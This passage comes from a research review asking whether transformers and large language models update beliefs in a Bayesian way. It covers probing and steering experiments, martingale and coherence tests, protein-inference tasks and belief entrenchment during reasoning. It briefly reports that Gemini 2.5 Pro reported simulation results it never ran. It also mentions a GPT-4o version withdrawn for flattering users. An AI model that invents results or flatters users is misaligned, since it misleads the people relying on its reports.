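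The theory also predicts when one attention head, a single set of attention weights, will not be enough. Suppose the process stays in its current state with probability 0.2 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.4. An A one step back is evidence against state 1 now, while an A two steps back is weak evidence for it. The corrections have to alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head did worse on such processes, and those with two heads used one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones.

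A theory that predicts the weights in this much detail is better evidence about computation than a probe alone. But the formula matched the intermediate activity well only when each state emitted its own symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. Piotrowski and colleagues also have no equation for the MLP's part of the computation, which stretches and compresses the intermediate shape into the exact one. The result is close to the Bayesian posterior, but the transformer doesn't reach it by taking the previous posterior as a prior and multiplying by a likelihood.

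### Teaching a language model to imitate a Bayesian

Language models are harder to study because nobody knows the correct posterior for ordinary text. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore gave them a task with a known correct posterior. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each of the 624 possible users has fixed preferences, which the model has to infer from the user's choices.

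The standard of comparison is the Bayesian Assistant, a program that starts with equal probabilities for all 624 users and updates them by Bayes' rule after every choice. Its recommendations match the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most of the language models barely improved between the first and fifth rounds.

The researchers fine-tuned three smaller models, training them further on conversations from this task, with ten conversations for each user. In one version the assistant always recommended the flight the user preferred, and in the other it gave the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B. The hotel and shopping scores are from the final round, and neither task was part of the fine-tuning.

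| Fine-tuning | Flights, after one round | Flights, after five | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| On true answers | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| On the Bayesian's recommendations | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |

Training on the Bayesian's recommendations works better than training on the true answers, even though the recommendations are sometimes wrong. By the log-loss theorem, the best forecast of the true answer is the posterior predictive, so training on true answers should also reward Bayesian inference. The true answers are probably less effective because they are noisier. Early in a conversation, the user's choice of flight depends partly on facts the model hasn't seen. The Bayesian's recommendation depends only on the prior and on choices the model has also seen, so it is easier to learn from a limited number of conversations.

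The gains in web shopping show that the models learned something more general than a table of flight recommendations. But paying more attention to a user's earlier choices would also improve performance in web shopping, whether or not the models used probabilities. Qiu and colleagues left for later work the question of how the models represent and update their beliefs.

### Four tests of the fine-tuned models

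Tsvilodub and colleagues studied this in the same models, which they tested for behaviour, representation, use and computation. The main results are for Gemma. Higher numbers are better for every measure except the two divergences.

| Test | Fine-tuned on the Bayesian | Fine-tuned on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Divergence of the decoded belief before the fifth choice | 0.25 | 0.40 |
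| Divergence of the decoded belief after the fifth choice | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Correct response to a changed belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Correct response to the other model's belief | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Agreement when an exact rule uses the decoded belief | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The first model's mistakes were also more Bayesian. When it disagreed with the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model. But both models were too confident, giving their preferred flight an average probability of more than 70%, while the Assistant's average was 46%.

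To test whether the model represented the beliefs, the researchers fitted probes that output a distribution over five possible strengths of preference for each feature. They measured the KL divergence from the Assistant's distribution, and the table gives the value at the best layer. For the belief before the fifth choice, a probe that always gave equal probabilities would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. The beliefs became readable between layers 15 and 25 of 42, and almost nothing could be read from the model before fine-tuning. But how well a probe could read the belief in a given conversation didn't predict how close the model's recommendation probabilities were to the Assistant's, so the probe results don't establish whether the model was using those beliefs.

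To test whether the model uses its internal beliefs, the researchers took each strong preference, such as a preference for short flights, and averaged the model's activity across the 500 conversations in which the Assistant was most confident of it. They mixed this average in equal parts with the model's own activity at eight layers and 33 tokens. Then they calculated which recommendations the Assistant would change if it held the new belief. The score is the average of two shares: the share of those recommendations that the model changed correctly, and the share of the others that it left unchanged. A model that never changes its answer therefore scores 0.5.

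The model trained on the Bayesian's recommendations scored 0.77. A random pattern of the same size had almost no effect. The model trained on true answers stayed near 0.5, although probes could read its beliefs fairly well. In the first model's upper layers, probes could still read the belief, but changing it had no effect, much like the coin network's unread unit.

Editing a single layer at a single token had no effect, so the researchers conclude that the information is distributed. Their preliminary runs, which tested only flight duration, suggest that it is spread more across tokens than across layers. A full-strength edit of one layer at 32 tokens scored 0.75, while an edit of eight layers at four tokens scored 0.63.

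This is good evidence that the model uses some representation of the user's preferences, but weaker evidence that it uses probabilities, because the inserted patterns all represent extreme preferences. An experiment that moved a belief from 0.6 to 0.7 and found a correspondingly small shift in the recommendation probabilities would be more convincing. The effect was weaker in Llama, and in Qwen the score was near chance.

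The researchers swapped the patterns that encode beliefs between the two Gemma models. Patterns from the Bayesian-trained model raised the score of the model trained on true answers from 0.52 to 0.61, so its low score was partly due to worse beliefs. It still fell short of the Bayesian-trained model's 0.77, which suggests that it also makes less use of its beliefs. The reverse swap lowered the Bayesian-trained model's score to 0.61. Part of the shortfall and the drop may instead come from small differences in how the two separately trained models encode the same belief.

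In the final test, the researchers replaced the model's own step from belief to choice with the Assistant's exact rule, which picked a flight by comparing expected utilities computed from the decoded beliefs. This improved agreement by only 0.02 for the Bayesian-trained model, so that model was already making nearly full use of beliefs of that quality. The gain for the other model was 0.09. Results were similar in Llama (0.03 and 0.10), but in Qwen the gains were 0.07 and 0.06, so the Bayesian-trained model had no advantage at this step.

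These results don't show how the model forms its beliefs from the user's choices, but a further experiment gives some evidence. The researchers blocked some of the attention connections so that the model could pass information only from each round to the next, as in sequential updating. Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When they instead let the model gather the evidence from all the rounds at the end, agreement fell only to 0.68. Both figures partly reflect the disruption, because the models weren't trained with blocked connections, but the difference suggests that the model depends more on collecting the evidence at once than on carrying a posterior forward. Attention in the Mess3 transformer also collected the evidence at once.

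### Belief dynamics in pretrained models

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) looked for Bayesian updating in language models without fine-tuning them for it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a persona, such as a psychopath, and measured the probability that the model's next answer would fit too. They also steered the model by adding m times a fixed vector to its activity. The vector is the average difference in activity between two contrasting sets of prompts.

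In their model, the log odds of an answer in persona after N examples are

a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the prior log odds, the last term is the evidence from the examples, and a converts the steering strength into log odds. For example, let b = −4, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log odds reach zero after 25 examples, and the persona becomes the more likely source of the answer from then on. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds brings this forward to the seventh example.

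The fitted formula predicted the model's average behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98. It also predicted how many examples the model needed before switching to the persona (r = 0.97). These predictions are useful to anyone worried that a long prompt could suddenly push a model into harmful behaviour.

The result is weaker evidence of Bayesian inference. As in Wurgaft and colleagues' account of training, evidence accumulates more slowly in the formula than it would for fixed hypotheses, and Bigelow and colleagues took the rate from earlier observations. They interpret steering as a change of prior because it shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the input. An extra piece of evidence would also do this, so the formula can't distinguish a changed prior from added evidence. A network whose output score was roughly a weighted sum of its activity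 would show the same additive effect without representing any hypotheses.

Steering worked only within a certain range of strengths and usually in only a few layers. It had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini. When Tsvilodub and colleagues tried the same kind of steering on the flight models, it scored at most 0.59, compared with 0.77 for replacing the activity.

*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), a companion to Agarwal and colleagues' experiments with known posteriors, reports that large language models, like the small transformers in those experiments, arrange their activity along an axis ordered by entropy. It explicitly does not claim that the large models compute true posteriors for natural language. This caution is justified, because any model that forecasts text well has to distinguish contexts where the next word is nearly certain from those where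 it isn't. An axis of this kind is therefore weak evidence of Bayesian updating about anything other than the next word.

### Beliefs across internal steps

These studies read or change beliefs that the network formed from evidence, but none tests belief states across internal steps such as repeated loops or written reasoning. The closest result compares the Mess3 transformer's activity before and after its MLP, because no new symbol arrives between the two. After three A's, the formula gives state 1 a probability of 0.827 before the MLP, and the exact value is 0.788. The first number is best understood as a step in calculating the second, since no observation could justify the change.

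A researcher could extend the experiment by training a looped transformer on Mess3 and applying the same probe after every pass. If the network receives the symbols again on every pass, the researcher could also add to the earlier test of running extra loops by overwriting the network's belief after the third pass. Later passes should correct the altered belief if the loop is searching for the posterior. If the loop instead uses its current state as a prior, the alteration should affect the final answer.

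## How language models update when new evidence arrives

Researchers can test a language model without looking inside it, by giving it evidence and checking whether its forecasts change as Bayes' rule requires. Several checks work even if nobody knows the correct posterior. If the order of the observations carries no information, as with repeated flips of one coin (statisticians call such data exchangeable), reordering them shouldn't change the model's forecast. If the model continues the sequence by generating more flips, its forecasts shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. And if it gives a prior, likelihoods and a posterior in separate answers, the posterior should be the one Bayes' rule gives from the other two. A model with an absurd prior could pass all of these checks, so some experimenters instead build a problem whose posterior they can calculate, and measure how far the model's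 answer is from it.

### Letting the model continue the data

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, imagine a company that is halfway through a drug trial with 100 patients and has a language model generate the other 50 outcomes. If the patients are exchangeable, then given the first n outcomes, every later patient has the same chance of recovery:

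P(xₙ₊₁ = 1 | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(xₙ₊ₖ = 1 | x₁, …, xₙ) for every k

For k = 2, the right side is the average of the forecasts the model might make after the next outcome, weighted by its own probabilities for that outcome. The expected next forecast must then equal the present one, which is the martingale property. For example, if 15 of 50 coin flips came up 1, a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives the next flip a probability of 16/52 ≈ 0.308 of being 1, and must give the hundredth flip from now the same probability.

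Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. The prompt stated that the observations were independent draws from one distribution. In the coin task, the models saw 20, 50 or 100 flips and then generated 200 continuations, each either half or twice as long as the observed data. The researchers compared the average of the first half of each continuation with that of the second half, and tested whether each sample was as closely related to the next one as to later ones. They then compared both results with the range from an exact Bayesian model.

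Most models passed the coin-flip tests when the continuations were short, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common in longer continuations. When Llama 2 and Mistral generated ten times as many flips as they had seen, the flips drifted steadily toward 1. In a task with normally distributed numbers whose mean was −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5's samples varied too little. Their variance was 0.711, but the prompt gave the variance as 1, and a Bayesian forecast must have a variance above 1 because the mean is also uncertain. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a task about fever and a made-up disease.

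A third check measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as they saw more flips. Uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few flips.

Falck and colleagues allowed for some error, since nothing in a transformer's design enforces the martingale property. A model with a 1% chance of deviating from the property at each step would do so at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones, so they concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers. They also calculated how large a deviation could be while leaving the model's implied mean and variance usable. The limit is tighter for the variance. After 50 flips of a fair coin, the posterior variance of the coin's bias is only about 0.005, so an error of 0.005 would be as large as the variance itself.

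They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This conclusion assumes that the coin never changes. A model whose flips drift toward 1 could be doing perfect Bayesian updating under the hypothesis that the coin changes. But the prompt had ruled that out, so the models at least failed to use the information in the prompt. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may have made this worse, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only instruction-tuned models and generally did worst.

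### Averaging over orders

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exactly exchangeable, but ask how much this costs in predictive accuracy. Let b be the Bayesian forecast, q_g the model's forecast when it reads the examples in order g, and q̄ the average of its forecasts over all the orders considered. Writing D for the KL divergence,

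average over g of D(b, q_g) = D(b, q̄) + J

J is the average over b of log q̄ minus the average of log q_g. It is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The forecast from a single order therefore has, on average, a log loss J higher than that of the averaged forecast.

This equation is true of any forecaster, good or bad. Suppose a model sees the same coin flips in two different orders, and forecasts heads with probability 0.4 after one and 0.6 after the other. If the correct forecast is 0.5, the average of the two is perfect and each separate forecast is off by 0.029 bits, so J is 0.029 bits. If the correct forecast is 0.3, J is still 0.029 bits, but the averaged forecast is off by 0.119 bits. The proof therefore doesn't show that language models are Bayesian on average, which only measurements can show.

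On simple problems, a language model's forecasts can come close to Bayesian ones. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B sequences of two or four symbols and mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into its predictions to avoid zero probabilities. After four observations, the forecast averaged over orderings diverged from the Bayesian one by 0.011 bits with two symbols and 0.116 bits with four. After 256 observations, these divergences had fallen to 0.002 and 0.005 bits. Forecasts from single orderings were also close by then, at 0.020 and 0.039 bits, but the researchers measured these divergences in the opposite direction, so they aren't strictly comparable with the averaged figures. The match was worse for numerical regression, where the divergence was still 0.131 bits with one input variable and 100 examples.

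Many sensible forecasting rules would be nearly correct after 256 observations, so Chlon and colleagues also tested whether the models simply forecast the observed frequencies. After a single head, the observed frequency of heads is 1, while their Bayesian reference gives heads a probability of 0.75. When the models had seen few examples, their forecasts were clearly closer to the Bayesian reference than to the observed frequencies. They weren't consistently closer to it than to a rule that adds one to each count, which gives 2/3 after one head. That rule is also Bayesian, with a uniform prior, so the test rules out raw frequencies but doesn't settle which prior the models have.

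The order effects come at least partly from positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position in a transformer's input. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin flips with four common encodings and with none. Order had a small but measurable effect in the transformers with an encoding, and no effect beyond rounding error in the one without. The design guaranteed the lack of effect, because the transformer without an encoding pooled its inputs in a way that ignores order. In language models, each token can usually attend only to earlier ones, which can make order matter even without a positional encoding, so the experiment doesn't show that encoding is the only cause.

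In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position numbers at each example reduced the variation between example orders by a factor of about 21. The model's forecasts didn't improve, as its log loss rose slightly from 0.616 to 0.636. In a control task where the position of the first example mattered, the same change raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660.

Averaging over orders can't make the models that failed the martingale test pass it, because Falck and colleagues had already shuffled the observed data for every continuation in their first two checks. The two sets of results are still compatible, because Chlon and colleagues scored single forecasts made from outside data, while in a long continuation each forecast depends on the model's own earlier samples and small errors can accumulate. Averaging also has little practical value on ordinary questions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, averaging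 over 16 orders of the examples lowered the log loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 70%.

### Biased priors and old flips

A model's wrong forecast after a few coin flips may come from its prior rather than from how it updates. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked several small open models to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". All of them favoured heads, and models without instruction tuning generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different rate. Including example flips in the prompt worked better than stating the rate. As few as three examples improved the forecasts considerably, though a hundred didn't remove the error completely.

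Suppose a model's prior is equivalent to ten earlier flips, seven of them heads, and the coin lands heads 20% of the time. After ten flips with two heads, the correct Bayesian update gives an estimate of 9/20 = 0.45, which is still far from the true rate. After 100 flips with 20 heads, it gives 27/110 ≈ 0.245. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the deviation in their experiments comes from priors like this one.

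However, their data also show that the models don't update like a Bayesian who assumes one unchanging coin. They gave the models 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 flips at 25%. Such a Bayesian would end with a probability of heads near 0.50, but the models moved further toward the new rate. A modified rule, which multiplies the stored counts of heads and tails by a factor γ slightly below 1 before each flip, fitted the models much better. With γ = 0.95, for example, the final forecast is about 0.29.

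A fixed discount, like the fixed learning rate in the Kalman filter example, is compatible with Bayesian updating if the coin may change, as it did in this experiment. The same discount would be an error in Falck and colleagues' task, where the prompt said that the coin stayed the same.

### Comparing a model's prior, likelihoods and posterior

For everyday statements, nobody has a correct posterior, but one can still compare a model's probabilities with each other. Dividing Bayes' rule for one hypothesis c₁ by the rule for another, c₂, and taking logarithms gives

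log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

The left side is the change in the log odds, and the right side is the change that the model's own likelihoods imply. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measures both sides and defines the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) as the correlation between them. In one example, the hypotheses are that the speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers". Each probability comes from the model's token probabilities in a separate run. The dataset has ten categories and 6,460 comparisons.

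| Model | Weights (billions) | Updates in the right direction | BCC | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 64.4% | 0.477 | 0.351 |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 67.9% | 0.595 | 0.329 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 73.8% | 0.658 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 74.7% | 0.739 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 74.3% | 0.667 | 0.390 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 75.8% | 0.743 | 0.482 |

Across the models tested, the BCC had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of weights. The gradient is the typical size of the observed update per unit of expected update, and should be 1. It was below 0.5 for every model in the table, so the models updated too little.

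The BCC can't detect this because a correlation ignores scale. Suppose a model changes its log odds by half the correct amount after every flip. If the fair coin and the one that lands heads 80% of the time start out equally likely, ten heads in a row should raise the probability of the biased coin to 0.991, but this model would reach only 0.913. Its BCC would still be 1. Noise in the measured likelihoods may also partly explain the low gradients, since it lowers a regression gradient even for a perfect updater. Imran and colleagues suspect that the low gradients are connected to the evidence sentences, which the models assigned much lower probabilities than the names of the hypotheses.

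The improvement with size didn't appear in the coin experiments. Gupta and colleagues tested the Pythia family from 70 million to 12 billion weights and found that the largest model was, if anything, worse at using the flips. In Imran and colleagues' tests of models from the same family, however, the BCC rose from 0.505 at 210 million weights to 0.681 at 12 billion. Larger models have learned more about authors and their readers, which could improve the match between likelihoods and posteriors without making the models better at counting flips. Neither study tested reasoning models.

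### Bets that a model is sure to lose

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested language models after first checking whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with each other. For this check they used Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each seem fair to the person accepting them but together lose money whatever happens. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% probability that China would blockade Taiwan before a certain date and, in a separate conversation, an 88% probability that it would not. Someone with these beliefs should be willing to pay $1.23 for two bets that together pay exactly $1.

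The researchers gave three models 30 scenarios about future events. Some tested whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to one. Others tested whether a model gives a stricter condition a higher probability than a looser one, or whether rewording a question changes its answer. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions were asked in sequence in one conversation, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

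The first of these results probably exaggerates the incoherence. The models chose their answers partly at random, so two separate conversations could disagree even about an identical question, and the researchers counted any discrepancy, however small. Some pairs of questions also don't match exactly. For example, the researchers treated Elon Musk's removal as Tesla's chief executive as the opposite of his still holding the job on January 1, but he could resign.

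The second result doesn't require the model to have any stable belief, because its first answer is still in the conversation and it can subtract that answer from one. Filbry and colleagues similarly attribute the conflicts between conversations to the lack of a persistent shared representation. Gemini had trouble with the number-guessing game in the first section for much the same reason, since it had no written record of its choice.

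### Twenty Questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues then tested updating on two tasks. In Twenty Questions, a model tried to identify one of 40 animals from yes-or-no answers. After each answer, it rated how well each animal on a changing list fit all the answers so far, and the researchers rescaled the ratings into a posterior. For comparison, they asked the same model how likely each individual answer was for each animal and multiplied those probabilities.

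Suppose three answers each have a probability of 0.9 for an otter and 0.6 for a beaver. The products are 0.729 and 0.216, so the otter should have a posterior probability of 0.77. If the model rates the overall fit as 0.8 and 0.5, its posterior for the otter is 0.62, which is inconsistent with the likelihoods it gave for the individual answers. The comparison assumes that the answers are independent once the animal is known. If the model is unsure whether an animal counts as aquatic, that doubt affects its answers to any two questions about water, and multiplying their probabilities counts the doubt twice. The two posteriors could therefore differ somewhat even in a coherent model.

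The other task, ProteinWorld, has an external standard. Each of its five artificial worlds contains eight fictional proteins, eight hidden attributes and six experiments. The prompt gives the prior, each protein's distribution for every attribute, and how each experiment's result depends on the attributes. Because the names and numbers are new, the model can't recall the answers from training. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one normally distributed attribute exactly.

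In a smaller example with four proteins, an experiment returns −1.466. The normal density at that value is 0.354 for a protein called Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. With equal priors, Xylocorein therefore has a posterior probability of 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B identified the right protein but gave it a probability of only 0.643. That corresponds to odds of less than 2 to 1, while the evidence supports odds of about 29 to 1. With reasoning, the model gave 0.967.

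The full experiments followed the same pattern. All five open models, run without reasoning, diverged substantially from the reference posteriors after a few observations on both tasks. By the end, they gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than did a Bayesian program that chose its own questions or experiments. The two older models did especially badly, falling to nearly zero accuracy in Twenty Questions and doing no better than chance on proteins.

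Three of the models could reason before answering, and all three did better when they did so. Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent in Twenty Questions for up to ten answers. On the simple protein task, the reasoning models' divergence stayed close to zero however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma identified proteins as well as the Bayesian program did. The remaining errors came from arithmetic slips and running out of tokens before the last step. The models also wasted thousands of tokens rechecking correct answers.

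### Posteriors without a formula

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the attributes affect one another nonlinearly, and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on several of them. There is no formula for the likelihoods, so one has to estimate them by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing many random sets of attributes and averaging. The table shows a small example after two experiments, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers under three conditions. The divergences in the last row are calculated from the probabilities above them, with zeros replaced by one in a million, as in the study.

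| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| Divergence (nats) | – | 1.07 | 4.9 | under 0.01 |

With reasoning only, Gemini set up the problem correctly and recognized that it needed a simulation. It couldn't run one, but it described the sampling and reported results anyway. When told not to simulate, it reasoned from the average attributes of each protein and ruled out two proteins whose combined probability should have been 0.42. Gemma 4 31B recognized that it couldn't run code and used an approximation instead, so not all reasoning models invent simulation results.

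The second answer scores much worse on the divergence, even though it misplaces less probability in total (0.42 compared with 0.59). Filbry and colleagues chose a measure that heavily penalizes ruling out a hypothesis that could still be true, because a Bayesian can't raise a hypothesis's probability once it is zero.

When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a simulation with a million samples per protein and came close to the reference. Its average divergence across all the worlds was also close to zero. This is strong evidence that a language model with the right tool can find posteriors too complicated for a formula, though it comes from one model.

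The reference has a weakness. Filbry and colleagues average the likelihood of each experiment separately and then multiply the averages, while Gemini's program multiplies the likelihoods for each sampled set of attributes and then averages the products. The two methods give different answers when two experiments depend on the same attribute. If an attribute is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and two error-free experiments both measure it as 1, the first method gives that result a probability of 1/4 and the second gives 1/2. The second is correct if the protein keeps the same attributes throughout. The researchers attribute the small remaining gap to sampling noise, but some of it may come from this difference.

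### Calculating a posterior and holding a belief

A reasoning model that solves the simple protein problem writes down the prior, evaluates a likelihood for each protein, multiplies the two and rescales the results. Its answer is Bayesian because it has carried out Bayes' rule as arithmetic. A person with a pencil and the formula could do the same without otherwise thinking in probabilities.

The intermediate states of such a calculation need not be beliefs. Partway through, Gemma's text contains a density of 0.354 for Xylocorein and none yet for Nebulase. That number is used to compute the posterior, but it doesn't measure the model's confidence at that point. When models ran out of tokens before rescaling, they gave partly updated distributions that match neither the prior nor the posterior. With code, the network writes a program and Python does the averaging, so most of the calculation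 takes place outside the network's states.

The protein task also doesn't require the model to carry a belief from one experiment to the next, because each prompt repeats the original prior and lists every result so far. One prompt format in *BayesBench* (2026) has a similar limitation. It reveals coin flips one message at a time, but the last message gives the total numbers of heads and tails, so a model can forecast correctly from those totals without updating after the earlier messages.

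A model that can calculate a posterior can still give incoherent probabilities when the prompt supplies no prior or likelihoods. Gemma 4 31B, which solved the simple protein problem exactly, gave a 70% probability that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026. In a separate conversation, it gave 80% to a close below $140.

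## How language models' stated beliefs move during reasoning

Gemma's incompatible forecasts about Nvidia came from separate conversations, but a model can also change its forecast within a single answer, as it reasons without new outside information. A limited reasoner may learn from her own calculations, but under the martingale property nobody who knows her present belief should be able to predict which way the next step will move it. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models meet this requirement on questions with no formula for the answer.

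### The Martingale Score

The test is a linear regression of each change in belief on the belief before it:

b_after − b_before = β₀ + β₁ · b_before + error

He and colleagues call the slope β₁ the Martingale Score, which should be zero if the martingale property holds. A positive slope usually means that high beliefs rise and low beliefs fall. They call this pattern belief entrenchment and regard it as a statistical sign of confirmation bias. Their published slopes are per reasoning step, so the effect can accumulate. With a slope of 0.1, the gap between beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6 grows from 0.20 to 0.22 after one step and to about 0.52 after ten.

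Some of the questions were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, chosen so that the models could not have seen the outcomes in training. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. In the rest, the model acted as an area chair at the machine learning conference ICLR and decided whether to accept a paper based on its abstract and reviews. The model always had the relevant material from the start, so its reasoning consisted of internal steps.

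The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models. Each model ran without a system prompt, with one that encouraged critical thinking, and with one that told it to argue only for its existing belief. In 54 settings the model reasoned step by step (chain of thought), and in another 54 it debated a copy of itself.

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought settings. The reported averages were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper review, but the last figure is an average of the slopes' absolute values. The table keeps the signs and shows how many of the 18 slopes for each task were significantly positive.

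| Questions | Chain of thought: average slope | Significantly positive | Debate: average slope | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | 15 | −0.01 | 0 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 18 | 0.07 | 4 |
| Paper review | 0.06 | 15 | 0.14 | 11 |

All three negative chain-of-thought slopes occurred in paper review, when the prompt told the model to argue only for its existing belief. The researchers included that prompt partly to check that the score rises when a model is deliberately stubborn, so negative slopes are unexpected here. One possible explanation is that the model argued for the same verdict on most papers. If every belief ended at 0.2, the beliefs that started furthest from 0.2 would move the most, and the slope would be −1, however one-sided the arguments were.

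The score can also miss a violation completely. If every belief rose by 0.1 at every step, anyone could predict the next change, but the slope would be zero. β₀ would account for the whole drift, and it is not part of the score.

The prompts made little difference. The average score was 0.082 with the stubborn prompt, 0.075 with none and 0.072 with the critical one, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The researchers also ran a few tests on the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users. Without a system prompt, it scored 0.016 on forecasting and 0.070 on ChangeMyView, compared with 0.002 and 0.067 for the version in the main tests. Although the prompts differed somewhat between the two sets of tests, the scores evidently did not clearly distinguish the flattering version from the other.

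He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. The forecasting results support this, since 12 of the 18 debate slopes were negative and none was significant. The other results are less clear. On ChangeMyView, GPT-4o without a system prompt had a non-significant slope of 0.094 in debate and a significant slope of 0.067 in chain of thought. The debate slopes are apparently measured less precisely, so their lack of significance is weak evidence against entrenchment. In paper review, the average slope was more than twice as large in debate as in chain of thought, though one debate turn may contain much more argument than one reasoning step.

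### What the judge model measures

The beliefs in these regressions come from a judge model, GPT-4o, rather than directly from the model that is reasoning. The judge receives the question and the full list of reasoning steps, and gives a probability after each one. The first entry in the list is blank, so the judge's rating there is its belief before any reasoning. The judge is told to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". The score therefore describes how the reasoning would change a reader's belief, which may differ from how the reasoning model's own belief changed.

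He and colleagues chose this method because language models' self-reported probabilities are often unreliable. To check the judge, GPT-4o, they compared its ratings with those of three other models and two people. The correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.88, although the two people rated only 20 and 18 problems. This agreement suggests that the ratings aren't arbitrary, but all the judges could still share an error.

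Random error in the ratings can't easily explain a positive slope, because it pushes the slope down. Suppose the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2, and each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A rating that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one, so the measured belief seems to fall. If the true slope is zero, the measured slope will be

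−0.1² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = −0.01/0.05 = −0.2

This bias is larger than any of the average slopes in the table, so independent errors of this size would make entrenchment look much weaker than it is. But the judge rates all the steps of a chain in one reply, so its errors are probably similar from one step to the next. An error that is the same in two successive ratings cancels out of the change in belief. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.9, the bias in this example shrinks to −0.02.

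The judge's format can also push the slope up, because the judge can read the later steps before it rates the earlier ones. The instructions tell it to consider only the current and previous steps, but it may not manage to ignore the rest. Suppose the true change in one step is unpredictable and has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the judge's rating before the step already includes 30% of that change. A rating that is slightly high because the belief is about to rise is then followed by the remaining 70% of the rise. If the beliefs again have a standard deviation of 0.2, the measured slope is

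0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1² / (0.2² + 0.3² × 0.1²) ≈ 0.05

Even if the true slope were zero, the measurements would therefore show an entrenchment effect about as large as the one the researchers found. The human raters followed the same procedure as the judge models, so their agreement doesn't rule this out. Showing the judge each step in a separate conversation would rule it out.

### Hedged first answers

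Even when a positive slope is measured correctly, the model may have become more confident than its evidence justifies, or its first answer may have been too cautious. For example, suppose a model moves from 0.7 to 0.8 on some questions and from 0.3 to 0.2 on an equal number of others. The slope is 0.5 whatever the correct probabilities are. The table gives the expected Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

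| Correct probability | Forecast before | Forecast after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

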